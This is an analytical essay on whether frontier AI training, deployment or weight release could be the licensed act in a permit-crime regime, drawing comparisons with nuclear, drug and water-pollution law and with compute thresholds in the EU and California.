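# Whether frontier AI development has a definable act that a license, and a crime of acting without one, could attach to

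## What a permit crime needs from the act it licenses

A permit crime is an offense of doing a regulated act without a required license, or in breach of the license's terms, whether or not harm follows. American federal law contains many, such as knowingly holding plutonium, selling an unapproved drug or discharging waste from a pipe without the government's permission. It is less obvious whether frontier AI development includes an act that a license could cover. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, and making one takes many people and machines a long time. Some part of that work would have to be a licensable act, meaning conduct defined precisely enough that the law can forbid it to anyone without a license.

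The question has recently become practical. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary warned Anthropic of criminal and civil penalties if it gave foreign nationals access to two of its models without a license, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

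### The elements

A prosecutor in a permit case has to prove that the defendant did the defined act, had no valid license for it or broke the terms of one, and had whatever mental state the statute names. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution* describes such a crime under the Clean Water Act. A person commits it by negligently or knowingly discharging a pollutant from a point source, such as a pipe, into a water of the United States without a permit or in violation of one. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the discharge harmed people or wildlife. A first knowing violation carries up to three years in prison, a fine of $5,000 to $50,000 per day, or both.

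Prosecutors must prove more when danger is an element of the crime. EPA says the separate offense of knowing endangerment also requires that the defendant knew, at the time, that the violation put another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum sentence rises to fifteen years. Other crimes require proof that the defendant caused an actual injury. Both kinds of crime would be a poor fit for AI. A developer who thought a model was harmless would not have known of the danger, and a harm that reaches its victims months later, through a stranger's use of the model, is hardly imminent. In a permit case, the prosecutor can prove the act and the missing license without having to prove danger, injury or causation.

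Permit crimes usually require that a person act "knowingly", which can mean only that they knew what they were doing. In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), two managers of a Honolulu sewage plant had told their staff to pump sludge straight into the sea, and said they believed their permit allowed it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the government had to prove only that they knew they were discharging pollutants, not that they knew it was illegal. Following the Supreme Court, it reasoned that with dangerous materials "the probability of regulation is so great" that courts presume anyone handling them knows of the rules. The judges said guns were different because about half of American homes had one and owning one gives no such warning. Congress can require more by writing "willfully", which in most US licensing crimes means knowing that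 the conduct is unlawful. It can also require less. For example, the agency's summary of an 1899 statute against building in navigable waters without a permit names no mental state. No court has yet had to decide whether to presume that people handling a large AI model know of the rules, as with sewage, or not, as with guns.

A legislature might punish unlicensed acts that may have hurt nobody partly because, when disasters are rare, a penalty that applies only after one happens is a weak deterrent. Suppose that a reckless act has one chance in a thousand of causing a catastrophe, and that every catastrophe leads to a conviction and thirty years in prison. The expected sentence for doing it once is about eleven days. Now suppose that doing the same act without a license carries a three-year sentence, and that prosecutors catch only one offender in ten. The expected sentence is about 110 days.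 The figures are invented and few people weigh crimes this way, but the deterrent would still be weak without them. Punishment after a disaster also can't undo the harm, and a license lets an official review the act beforehand. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, attributes much of the support for AI licensing to the worry that the harms could be too severe to leave to a system such as liability, which takes effect only after they occur.

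A permit crime covers everyone who does the act without a license, including people who would have harmed no one. Smith, who favors licensing, concedes that overbroad restrictions could entrench a handful of powerful companies or halt progress for no good reason. How serious this drawback is depends on how well the legislature has chosen the act.

### Four tests for the act

A manslaughter case is easier because someone has died. People already know that killing is wrong, the body is evidence that something happened, the inquiry into the cause of death leads to a person, and the loss justifies the punishment. A permit crime may involve no death or injury, so the definition of the act has to supply what the harm otherwise would. The definition therefore has to pass four tests.

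People must be able to recognize the act before they do it. Treating sewage and training a model are both useful, lawful work, and become criminal only when done without a required permit. A person who cannot tell beforehand whether a plan requires a permit has no fair chance to apply for one. American constitutional law calls this requirement fair notice, meaning that a criminal law must let people know in advance what it forbids.

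The act must also be provable afterward. About forty times between April 1988 and June 1989, mostly at night, the Honolulu plant pumped out sludge by a route that bypassed its own sampler. Its managers told state inspectors that there was no problem, but the discharges had put about 436,000 pounds of solids into the water near a popular surfing beach. Lifeguards complained, the FBI investigated, and an employee who had taken part in the dumping testified. An act that leaves no such physical evidence must leave some other trace, and that trace has to show that the defendant crossed the line in the statute, not just that the defendant did something close to it.

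The act must also be attributable to a human being, because companies train models but cannot go to prison. In water law, the U.S. Code's *Title 33, §1319* defines "person" to include responsible corporate officers. Attribution was simple in the Honolulu case because the two managers had given the orders themselves. It is harder when several parties each do part of the act. The Ninth Circuit contrasted its sewage managers with the defendant in an earlier case, *Speach*, who had transported hazardous waste to a site that had no permit. In *Speach*, the court had required proof that the transporter knew he was violating the statute, because he was not the person best placed to know the site's permit status. A cloud company that rents its chips to an AI developer would be in roughly the same position as that transporter.

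Finally, the act must be closely enough connected to the danger to deserve punishment. The legislature has already judged the whole class of acts too dangerous to leave unlicensed, so the court in a permit case does not ask whether the particular discharge or model was dangerous. If the legislature defined the class badly, people who do not deserve punishment will be convicted. Environmental law raises the same worry. *Sentencing the Green-Collar Offender* (O'Hear 2004), a study of federal sentencing for environmental crimes, found that enforcement may catch violators who bear little blame.

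A definition that does well on one of these tests can do poorly on another. The act could be defined by compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, lists among compute's advantages that a developer can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterward, which is most of what recognition and proof require. But the article recommends compute only as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, because it does not precisely indicate how harmful a model may be. A crime of training, without a license, a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon would closely match the danger, but the developer might not be able to recognize the act until it was over. Smith observes that even leading developers discover new capabilities after they have trained and deployed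 their models.

### Where in a model's life a license could attach

To build a model, a frontier developer needs thousands of specialized chips in a single cluster. It either owns the chips or rents them from a company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. A legislature could require a license to operate the cluster.

The next stage is training. The model begins as random numbers, called weights, and in pre-training the computers adjust them over an enormous and varied body of data until the model has general knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. A license could attach here to starting a training run above a compute threshold, a number of operations beyond which legal duties start. Refusing a license at this point is effective because the model does not yet exist, but for the same reason the refusal is hard to justify with evidence about the model.

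The developer then trains the model further on narrower data, on human ratings of its answers, or in using tools. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this later work as needing far less computation than pre-training. That description is out of date, because developers now use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards a model's good attempts at tasks. According to the same article, most estimates of training compute count only the final pre-training run, while the European Union's AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data. A training run is best understood as all the computation that sets the weights, because under the narrower count a developer could stay below a statute's threshold by moving work from pre-training to the later stage.

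A license could attach to the first internal deployment, when the developer's own staff or systems start using the model once its weights exist. Outsiders may not see this happen. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that published the letter (ARI, 2026), asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The boundary is hard to draw because reinforcement learning and safety testing both consist largely of running the model, so a statute would have to distinguish using a model from training or testing it.

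External deployment is easier to see. The licensable act is giving customers access to the model through a website or a programming interface, while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. Giving access is a continuing activity, which suits a statute that sets its fines by the day. The developer can also reverse it, as Anthropic did by suspending access to its two models when the June letter arrived.

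A developer may instead publish the weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models, so that anyone can download or modify them. Such an open-weight release is a good candidate for licensing because it happens in public and at a definite moment. Nobody can undo a release, though, so a regulator who learns of an unlicensed one can punish the developer but do very little about the model.

When other people change a model, someone has to decide whether the result is a new model. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3×10^25 operations as a separate covered model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative of the original. A license could attach to modification above such a threshold. Below it, the modifier would need no license, and only the original developer, who may know nothing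 about the change, could be required to hold one.

A legislature could require licenses at more than one point. In one of Smith's designs, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would apply for one license to train a model in them and another to deploy it. Another requires a license only for deployment, which the developer can get by showing that the training was also safe and secure. The weakness of this design is that a foreign state could steal the model from a poorly guarded cluster before the developer had applied for a license, and a developer who trained carelessly but never deployed would have committed no crime.

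### Acting without a license and breaching one

The Honolulu plant had a permit, and no one had to argue at any stage about whether a sewage plant needs one. The permit limited suspended solids and biochemical oxygen demand, which indicate how much solid and organic matter is in the discharge, to an average of 976 pounds a day over thirty days. The plant's managers went to prison for discharges that broke the permit, one for twenty-one months and the other for thirty-three.

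Congress often punishes the two kinds of offense alike, as it does in the Clean Water Act and the ocean-dumping statute. In the latter, *33 USC 1415* sets the same maximum of five years in prison for knowingly violating the statute, a regulation under it or a permit. Sometimes Congress punishes them differently, and operating without a permit can carry the smaller penalty. *33 U.S.C. § 2609* (2021), which concerns vessels that carry waste, sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 a day for operating without a permit and up to $25,000 a day for most other violations.

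For AI, the important difference between a rule about who must apply for a license and a condition in the license is how each has to be drafted. The rule has to work for everybody, including people the agency has never heard of, and it has to sort them correctly before they act. A license condition binds one holder, who has the document, so the agency can make it as specific as it likes. It could require the holder to keep the weights on particular machines, or to run a particular test before admitting outside users. A prosecution for breach therefore needs no further definition of who must apply, though it can still raise questions about what the condition means. The Honolulu managers claimed that their reading of the permit justified the dumping, and they attacked the permit as unconstitutionally vague, but the Ninth Circuit affirmed their convictions. Even so, that dispute was about the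 wording of a single permit that the plant had been operating under.

Water law also has the advantage that anyone who discharges a pollutant from a pipe needs a permit, whatever the amount. The 976-pound figure came later, in a document for one known plant. A compute threshold would instead determine who has to apply, so it would have to separate developers who need a license from strangers who don't.

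The government also has more ways to respond when a permit holder breaches a condition. As the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* explains, an agency can order corrective action, impose limited penalties or withdraw the permit, typically after a hearing in the last two cases. With an unlicensed developer, the agency has no license to withdraw and no conditions to enforce, so it must rely on orders, fines and the courts. A regime built on conditions therefore still needs a way to bring developers into it, whether a definition of the act, an order that names the company, or a benefit large enough that developers apply voluntarily.

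## The case that AI lacks an act like those in nuclear, drug and water law

Skeptics of AI licensing doubt that anyone can write a general rule for who must apply. They argue that the crimes of acting without a permit in nuclear, drug and water law work because each attaches to a definite thing, such as a metal, a medicine or a pipe. A model is a file of numbers that its maker can copy, alter and put to almost any use. How much this difference matters depends on what the older statutes forbid.

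### Nuclear material

Title 42 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to acquire, own, possess, transfer, import or export special nuclear material without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The term covers plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any other material the Commission adds. Section 2131 forbids making, possessing or using a reactor without a license. Under section 2272, willfully violating either ban carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

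The prosecutor does not have to show what the defendant wanted the plutonium for, and the ban has no minimum quantity. In most states, though, quantity determines who issues the license. These states license small amounts themselves under agreements with the Commission, and the eCFR's *Critical mass*, a section of the federal regulations, sets the upper limits at 350 grams of uranium-235, 200 grams of uranium-233 or 200 grams of plutonium. Anyone authorized to hold more than one kind divides each authorized amount by its limit and adds up the fractions, and the total may not exceed one, even if the amounts actually held are smaller. For example, a laboratory authorized to hold 140 grams of uranium-235, 40 grams of uranium-233 and 60 grams of plutonium has a total of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.9. If it wants another 30 grams of plutonium, the total rises to 1.05 and the laboratory must go to the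 Commission, although it is under the limit for each material.

Nobody has amended that rule since 1965. The amount of plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction is a fact of physics, so a line set safely below it does not go out of date. The line is also easy to check, because plutonium can be weighed. Under the eCFR, licensees' reporting and record-keeping duties start at one gram, and some research licensees must investigate when their plutonium differs from their records by more than 200 grams and by more than measurement error would explain.

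Model weights, unlike nuclear material, can be copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, acknowledges that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Giving away 100 grams of plutonium, or losing it to a thief, leaves the holder with 100 grams less, but a developer who shares a model or has its weights copied by a thief still has the original, and each recipient can pass on copies and keep their own.

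The best-known argument from this difference is by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023). Their *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* responded to proposals to let only licensed companies build the most advanced models. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so the government would have to find them by monitoring data centers, and that this monitoring would have to become increasingly intrusive as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, had taken 384 graphics chips sixty days to train, which they put at less than a million dollars. Their estimate holds at the low end of the prices they quote. The run comes to about 553,000 chip-hours, which would have cost about $800,000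 at $1.44 an hour and $2.3 million at $4.10.

The objection that malicious developers would ignore a license requirement is weaker than it seems. Smugglers also ignore the plutonium statute, and criminal penalties exist to punish people who break such rules. The objection matters only if the government can't find the offenders, which depends on how conspicuous the work is, not on whether the legislature has defined it.

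Falling compute requirements are the more serious objection. A 44-fold drop in seven years amounts to a halving about every fifteen months. If the computation required for a given ability fell at that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over four years, and many more people could afford it. A legislature could respond by licensing only the current frontier and leaving older abilities unlicensed. Kapoor and Narayanan anticipated this, and said that a compute threshold might be more feasible but would help for a few years at most. By comparison, the plutonium limits have worked for six decades.

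They have since restated the argument around a nuclear comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, they write, but it was "at least somewhat enforceable" because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, since the core techniques are well known and adversaries can match the leading models within months. They would rather build society's resilience to misuse from any source, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

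In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who has proposed nuclear-style institutions for AI, disputes the claim about bottlenecks. Belfield points out that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. On this view, the scarce input is hardware. The reply is a good one, but it concerns hardware rather than models, and it holds only while frontier training needs enormous concentrations of chips. Belfield acknowledges this and names better algorithms and training spread across many sites as developments that would weaken the case.

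Encryption software may be a closer precedent than plutonium because, like AI, it is dangerous and made of information. According to the Knight essay, the US government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The episode shows that a license requirement for software can fail, though this one failed partly because of the constitutional objection that code is speech, which nobody raises against plutonium controls. That objection may have limits. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of how courts might treat model licensing, concludes that the First Amendment may give algorithms and outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation.

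### New drugs

In drug law, the regulated act is a sale. Section 355 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, *New drugs*, prohibits introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approved application is in effect for it. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, and the prosecutor need not prove that the seller knew the drug lacked approval. The maximum rises to three years for a repeat offender or someone who meant to defraud or mislead. *21 USC 333* protects sellers further down the supply chain by exempting them from the lesser penalty if they can produce a signed guaranty from their supplier. A company that builds its service on someone else's model might want the same protection.

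A drug is an article that its seller intends for treating or preventing disease or otherwise affecting the body. The application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to show that the drug is safe and effective for the use on its label, so the intended use determines what to test. In a trial of a blood-pressure pill, people with high blood pressure take the proposed dose, and researchers measure their blood pressure and record what else happens to them.

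A general-purpose model has no label in this sense. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, made this one of its main objections to licensing. It contrasted such models with cars, whose crash tests imitate the collisions common on real roads. Researchers call the models "taskless" because developers train them on general patterns in text or images, and the full range of uses may be unknown when they are made. A regulator would then have to set a safety standard without knowing what the model is for. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) likewise listed the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the reasons drug-style approval, applied simplistically, would fit frontier AI badly.

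Guha and colleagues also raised the problem of updates. Unlike an approved pill, whose formula stays the same, a deployed model changes frequently as developers fix faults or adapt it to new conditions. An update can alter the model's behavior and risks, so it is unclear when a changed model would need a new license. The FDA already faces a small version of this problem with medical devices that use AI, of which it had approved 950 by August 2024. It has begun to accept plans that describe in advance which later changes the first approval will cover. But those devices do narrow jobs, and Guha and colleagues doubted that the agency's methods or timetable would suit frontier models. The median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, and leading AI developers now release new versions more often than that.

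The lack of an intended use makes it hard to decide who should get a license, but it doesn't make the crime less definite. A statute can forbid releasing a model without a license even while experts are still arguing about the tests. The crime might be unfair if the agency had no sensible basis for its decisions, or might amount to a ban if it never approved anything. Updates, however, make the crime itself harder to define. A developer with a license for last month's model has to know whether this month's is the same model, because if it isn't, offering it to customers is an offense.

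Skeptics also point to the late discovery of models' abilities, which Smith described and which Belfield gives as the reason governments turned to compute thresholds instead of regulating abilities directly. But drugs present the same problem, because nobody knows what a new compound does to people until some people have taken it. Drug law deals with this by basing the offense on the missing approval rather than the compound's effects, and by letting sponsors ship unapproved drugs to investigators for clinical trials under conditions that the FDA sets. A similar exemption could cover model testing, but it would be less protective, because an untested drug does little harm while it stays in the laboratory, whereas a thief could copy an untested model before the tests were over.

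### Discharges from a pipe

The Clean Water Act's permit crime rests on a ban in 33 USC 1311 and a permit system in section 1342, but its scope depends mostly on the definitions in section 1362. To discharge a pollutant is to add it to navigable waters from a point source, which is any "discernible, confined and discrete conveyance", such as a pipe, ditch, well or vessel. Congress left out rain running off farmland, which pollutes a great deal but has no outlet where anyone could take a sample.

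An inspector can sample the discharge from a pipe, and any laboratory will find much the same level of suspended solids in it. AI arguably has an outlet too, in the website or programming interface through which customers reach the model, but no instrument can measure how dangerous the output is. The same explanation of how a virus spreads may help a nurse or an attacker. Guha and colleagues observed that machine-learning research had no agreed standard for quantifying a property such as catastrophic risk, and that a duty to register models with dangerous capabilities therefore gave regulators nothing objective to apply.

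A sample of a model's behavior may also fail to represent the model. According to the same article, people can add to a model's abilities after its release by fine-tuning it, finding better ways to prompt it, or connecting it to other software. A regulator could correctly find a model below the threshold in March, then discover in June that a new prompting technique had put it above. Sewage can also vary from day to day, but finding a new way to discharge it doesn't make an earlier sample inaccurate.

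If nobody can measure danger directly, the statute needs a proxy. Guha and colleagues collected proposed criteria, including having dangerous capabilities, being a "sophisticated general-purpose" model, being more advanced than GPT-4, exceeding a given size or amount of training compute, and scoring at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The drafters of a 2024 bill still treated that score as a sign of an advanced model. Guha and colleagues warned that any such criterion could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and that regulators who used size would have to keep lowering the threshold as small models improved.

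Their evidence for the last point has held up only in part. They cited Alpaca, a small Stanford model from 2023, as a sign that better methods could draw frontier abilities out of small models. Alpaca was trained on answers written by a larger OpenAI model, so it is better evidence that developers can cheaply follow the frontier than that they can cheaply reach it. But cheap following is still a problem for a crime of building a dangerous model without a permit, because the followers are the developers the agency doesn't know about.

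Registration also raised practical worries. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 models, and if even a small share needed registration, the filings could overwhelm an agency. Even a rule that defines an act well may go unenforced. Sponsors of clinical trials have a clear duty to report results to a federal database, yet in one sample almost 55 percent of trials were in violation, and officials had avoided punishing anyone.

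### Frontier AI has no settled definition

Writers on the subject in 2025 and 2026 have not settled what is to be regulated. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reports that "frontier AI" has no agreed definition. Some define it by ability relative to today's best models, others add a capacity for severe harm, and others dismiss the phrase as hype. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, defines it as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art across a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months.

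Defining frontier AI relative to other companies' models suits an auditor, who can see which companies are ahead. Under a criminal statute, however, a company could need a license to release a model in January, while a rival could release an equally capable model two years later without one because better models had appeared in between. A company might also misjudge its own position, since it cannot see what rivals have built but not yet announced. Whether a material is plutonium, by contrast, does not depend on what anyone else has.

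An absolute measure avoids this but becomes outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses pre-training compute, an early trigger for frontier regulation, as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, and warns that a measure that works today may work less well in a year. It also grants that imperfect proxies can be easier to administer and more predictable for companies. That predictability matters a good deal when acting without a permit is a crime.

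Some recent proposals would regulate a process instead of a model, and they have the same problem. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation in general, cannot tell what a ban would prohibit. It might or might not cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to tidy up a training program, or one whose agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results.

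The federal government's position is no clearer. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported in July that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, had said the administration would not require formal licensing. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) was describing a federal framework that worked like licensing in practice. The administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. A crime can't rest on unpublished rules with unclear coverage, though an arrangement among officials and a few companies can run that way for a while.

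### The older acts have blurred edges too

Defenders of licensing can reply that the skeptics compare AI with an idealized version of the older law. In drug law, a jar of peppermint oil sold as a flavoring becomes a drug if its label promises to cure a bowel disease. Whether a drug is "new" depends on whether qualified experts generally recognize it as safe and effective for the use on its label, so an unchanged product can lose or gain that status as evidence comes in, much as a model can stop being frontier. Courts have kept the test workable by treating real disagreement among the experts as a sign that the drug is new, so sellers of an untested compound know it will count as new. A similar presumption might help with AI, provided that something else first narrowed the field to a manageable number of models.

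Even the nuclear statute does not fully settle which acts need a license. Its ban on unlicensed possession is broad, but the Commission can exempt quantities, uses and users that it finds pose no unreasonable risk, so what people may do depends on regulations as well as physics. World Nuclear News' *Lawsuit challenges NRC on SMR regulation* describes a suit by Texas, Utah and Last Energy, a developer of very small reactors, against a 1956 rule that requires a federal license for every reactor, whatever its size or risk. The statute refers to material "of significance to the common defense and security" or used so as to affect public health and safety, and the plaintiffs argue that the smallest reactors fall outside those words, as the American Nuclear Society's *Last Energy, Texas, Utah allege NRC overstepping in SMR regulation* reports. Camacho (2025), in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power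 over advanced reactors*, notes that states would probably take over the oversight of such reactors if the plaintiffs won.

Of the three fields, water law has become the least clear about which acts need a permit. In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), a Michigan developer had filled wetlands without a permit, and the nearest navigable water was eleven to twenty miles away. The government had sought a prison term of more than five years in a related criminal case. No majority of the Supreme Court agreed on a test for which wetlands count as waters of the United States. Four justices wanted a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water. Justice Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, wanted a "significant nexus" to navigable water, and landowners and prosecutors had to work with both tests.

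*County of Maui v. Hawaii Wildlife Fund* (2020) concerned a treatment plant that pumped about four million gallons of treated sewage a day into wells. The sewage then traveled half a mile through groundwater to the Pacific. The Clean Water Act names wells as point sources, so the dispute was over whether the sewage reached the ocean "from" one. The Court held that a plant needs a permit for the "functional equivalent" of a direct discharge, and listed seven factors that may bear on it. Time and distance will usually matter most, but the Court didn't set a limit in years or feet. The case therefore gives little support to a developer who objects that "frontier model" is vague.

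The Court was less tolerant in *Sackett v. EPA* (2023). An Idaho couple had put gravel on a house lot near a lake in 2007, and the agency had ordered them to restore it under threat of penalties of more than $40,000 a day. All nine justices ruled for the couple, and five adopted the surface-connection test, which removed many wetlands from the Act. The majority objected partly because the agency's reading exposed many landowners to criminal prosecution for something as ordinary as moving dirt, under a standard they could not readily apply. A court might therefore uphold an AI statute whose scope is unclear but greatly narrow what it covers.

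Congress has also deliberately defined a crime imprecisely. Chemists used to evade the drug schedules by slightly changing a drug's molecule. A 1986 law therefore treats an unlisted substance, called an analogue, as a controlled drug if its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, its effects are similar too, and the seller means people to consume it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which involved stimulants sold as "bath salts", the Supreme Court held that the prosecutor must prove either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know which substance it was, or that he knew what it was and knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court did not strike the law down for vagueness, reasoning that the need to prove knowledge eased that concern.

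A legislature could try the same with models by covering any new model substantially similar to one already on a list, but it would have to specify in what respect. Chemists disagree about whether two molecules are similar in structure, but they can at least agree on what each structure is. Models with unrelated weights can have nearly the same abilities, and a few hours of further training can make a model behave quite differently while barely changing its weights.

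### Which differences matter

The reply does refute the claim that a permit crime needs a precisely defined act, since none of the older regimes has one. But each of those regimes covers a large set of clear cases, and most disputes are about borderline ones. The case of the Honolulu managers who pumped sludge into the sea at night, for example, raised none of the questions in *Sackett*. Frontier AI may have clear cases too. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars to train its largest model knows what it is doing, and so does a company that puts that model on sale. The skeptics are wrong if they mean that no AI conduct is definite enough to forbid.

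The law also does not need a scarce substance. The drug statute applies to a sale and the water statute to a discharge, and neither the drug nor the sewage has to be rare. Scarcity makes offenders easier to find, but that is separate from defining the offense. Without an intended use, approval standards will be poor, but the act can still be defined. Drug regulators have also dealt for decades with products whose properties are discovered late.

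Unlike plutonium, model weights can be copied. A ban on possessing plutonium works because few people hold it and officials can take it away. If a developer published a model's weights, a ban on possessing them would criminalize everyone who had downloaded them, most of them harmless, and seizing one copy would leave the rest. A license has to take effect before the copies exist, so it would be better to attach it to something the developer does, such as training or releasing the model, than to possession.

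The other lasting difference is that the technology being regulated keeps changing. Developers update their models, other people modify them, and better methods let developers with smaller budgets reproduce existing capabilities. Courts and regulators could spend fifty years working out which waters the law covers because a wetland in 2023 was much the same as a wetland in 1972. An AI statute would need to give an official the power to revise the definition of the regulated act, and give developers a way to know which definition applied on the day they acted.

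## The case for licensing large training runs

To take effect before a model's weights exist, a license must attach to the training run or to something earlier, such as the chips. Anyone planning a run above a compute threshold would need permission first, as anyone building a nuclear reactor already does. Several legislatures have put the necessary definition into law, but so far they have used it to require disclosure, and developers don't need permission to train.

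### Why proponents choose the run

Nobody trains a frontier model by accident. The developer has to secure thousands of chips, collect the data and approve the budget months before the run begins. It therefore has time to apply for a license and lawyers who can tell it that it needs one. The couple in *Sackett*, who were filling a house lot with gravel, were in a much worse position to know what the law required.

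The cost also keeps the number of applicants small. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a threshold near the frontier spares small companies, universities and individual researchers, because they can't afford to reach it. When the article was written, no known model had passed 10^26 operations. After California adopted that figure in September 2025, the United States Studies Centre counted only three models that met the state's criteria, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

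A fixed threshold will not stay that selective. According to the article, only two models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2017, and over 200 had by the time it was published. The computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The threshold has to keep rising for the license to cover only the frontier, but the cheaper training that Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to is a reason to lower it.

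Proponents also rely on scaling laws, the regular relationship between the computation used to train a model and its performance. More computation reliably reduces a model's errors in predicting text, but particular abilities are harder to forecast. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its 2020 language model, the smaller versions could do almost no arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2×10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests score answers. That may not matter for licensing, since a model that starts getting the answers right is just as useful to an attacker either way. Compute is at best a rough guide to danger, but new abilities are most likely to appear first in the largest runs.

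The main advantage of requiring a license before training is that a refusal leaves no model for anyone to use or steal. The company also still has the money it would have spent on training. If the decision came at release instead, the company would already have spent that money and would press hard for approval.

### How a developer estimates the size of a run

The usual estimate of training compute is:

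operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter here is one of the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weight once the right answer is known takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their weights for a given token, and the formula counts only those, called active parameters.

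Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (2×10^11) × (5×10^13), or 6×10^25 operations, which is below a threshold of 10^26 but six times a threshold of 10^25. The developer knows both inputs before training starts, because it has to choose the model's size and gather the data. If it also planned to use the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.2×10^26, and a law with the 10^26 threshold would apply if it counted later stages of training.

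The European Commission uses similar arithmetic in its guidelines on general-purpose models. One of its examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission puts the model's training at 7.5×10^22 operations, matching the formula's result.

A developer can instead count chips and the hours they run. Another of the Commission's examples took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and used 6.5×10^23 operations. That is about 490 trillion operations a second per chip, around half the chip's rated speed. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 57 million chip-hours. Twenty thousand chips would need almost four months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $114 million.

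Under the guidelines, providers may choose either method and should make the estimate before pre-training begins, according to a law firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. The Commission considers the number "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice*. It is harder to estimate for the later stages of training, where disputes over what to count may open loopholes. Still, an error of 10 or 20 percent matters only to a developer whose plan is close to the threshold, and that developer can apply for a license to be safe.

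### Laws that already define the act

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The provider must then assess and reduce the risk, test and secure the model, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must also notify the Commission while developing such a model. But the provider doesn't have to wait for an answer before training. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* gave August 2, 2026, as the date from which the Commission could fine providers for breaching these duties. The Act caps the fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and has no prison terms for these providers.

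California's SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law adds duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also issue a report before releasing a model and disclose critical safety incidents. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation. The state does not approve or refuse training runs, and starting one carries no prison sentence.

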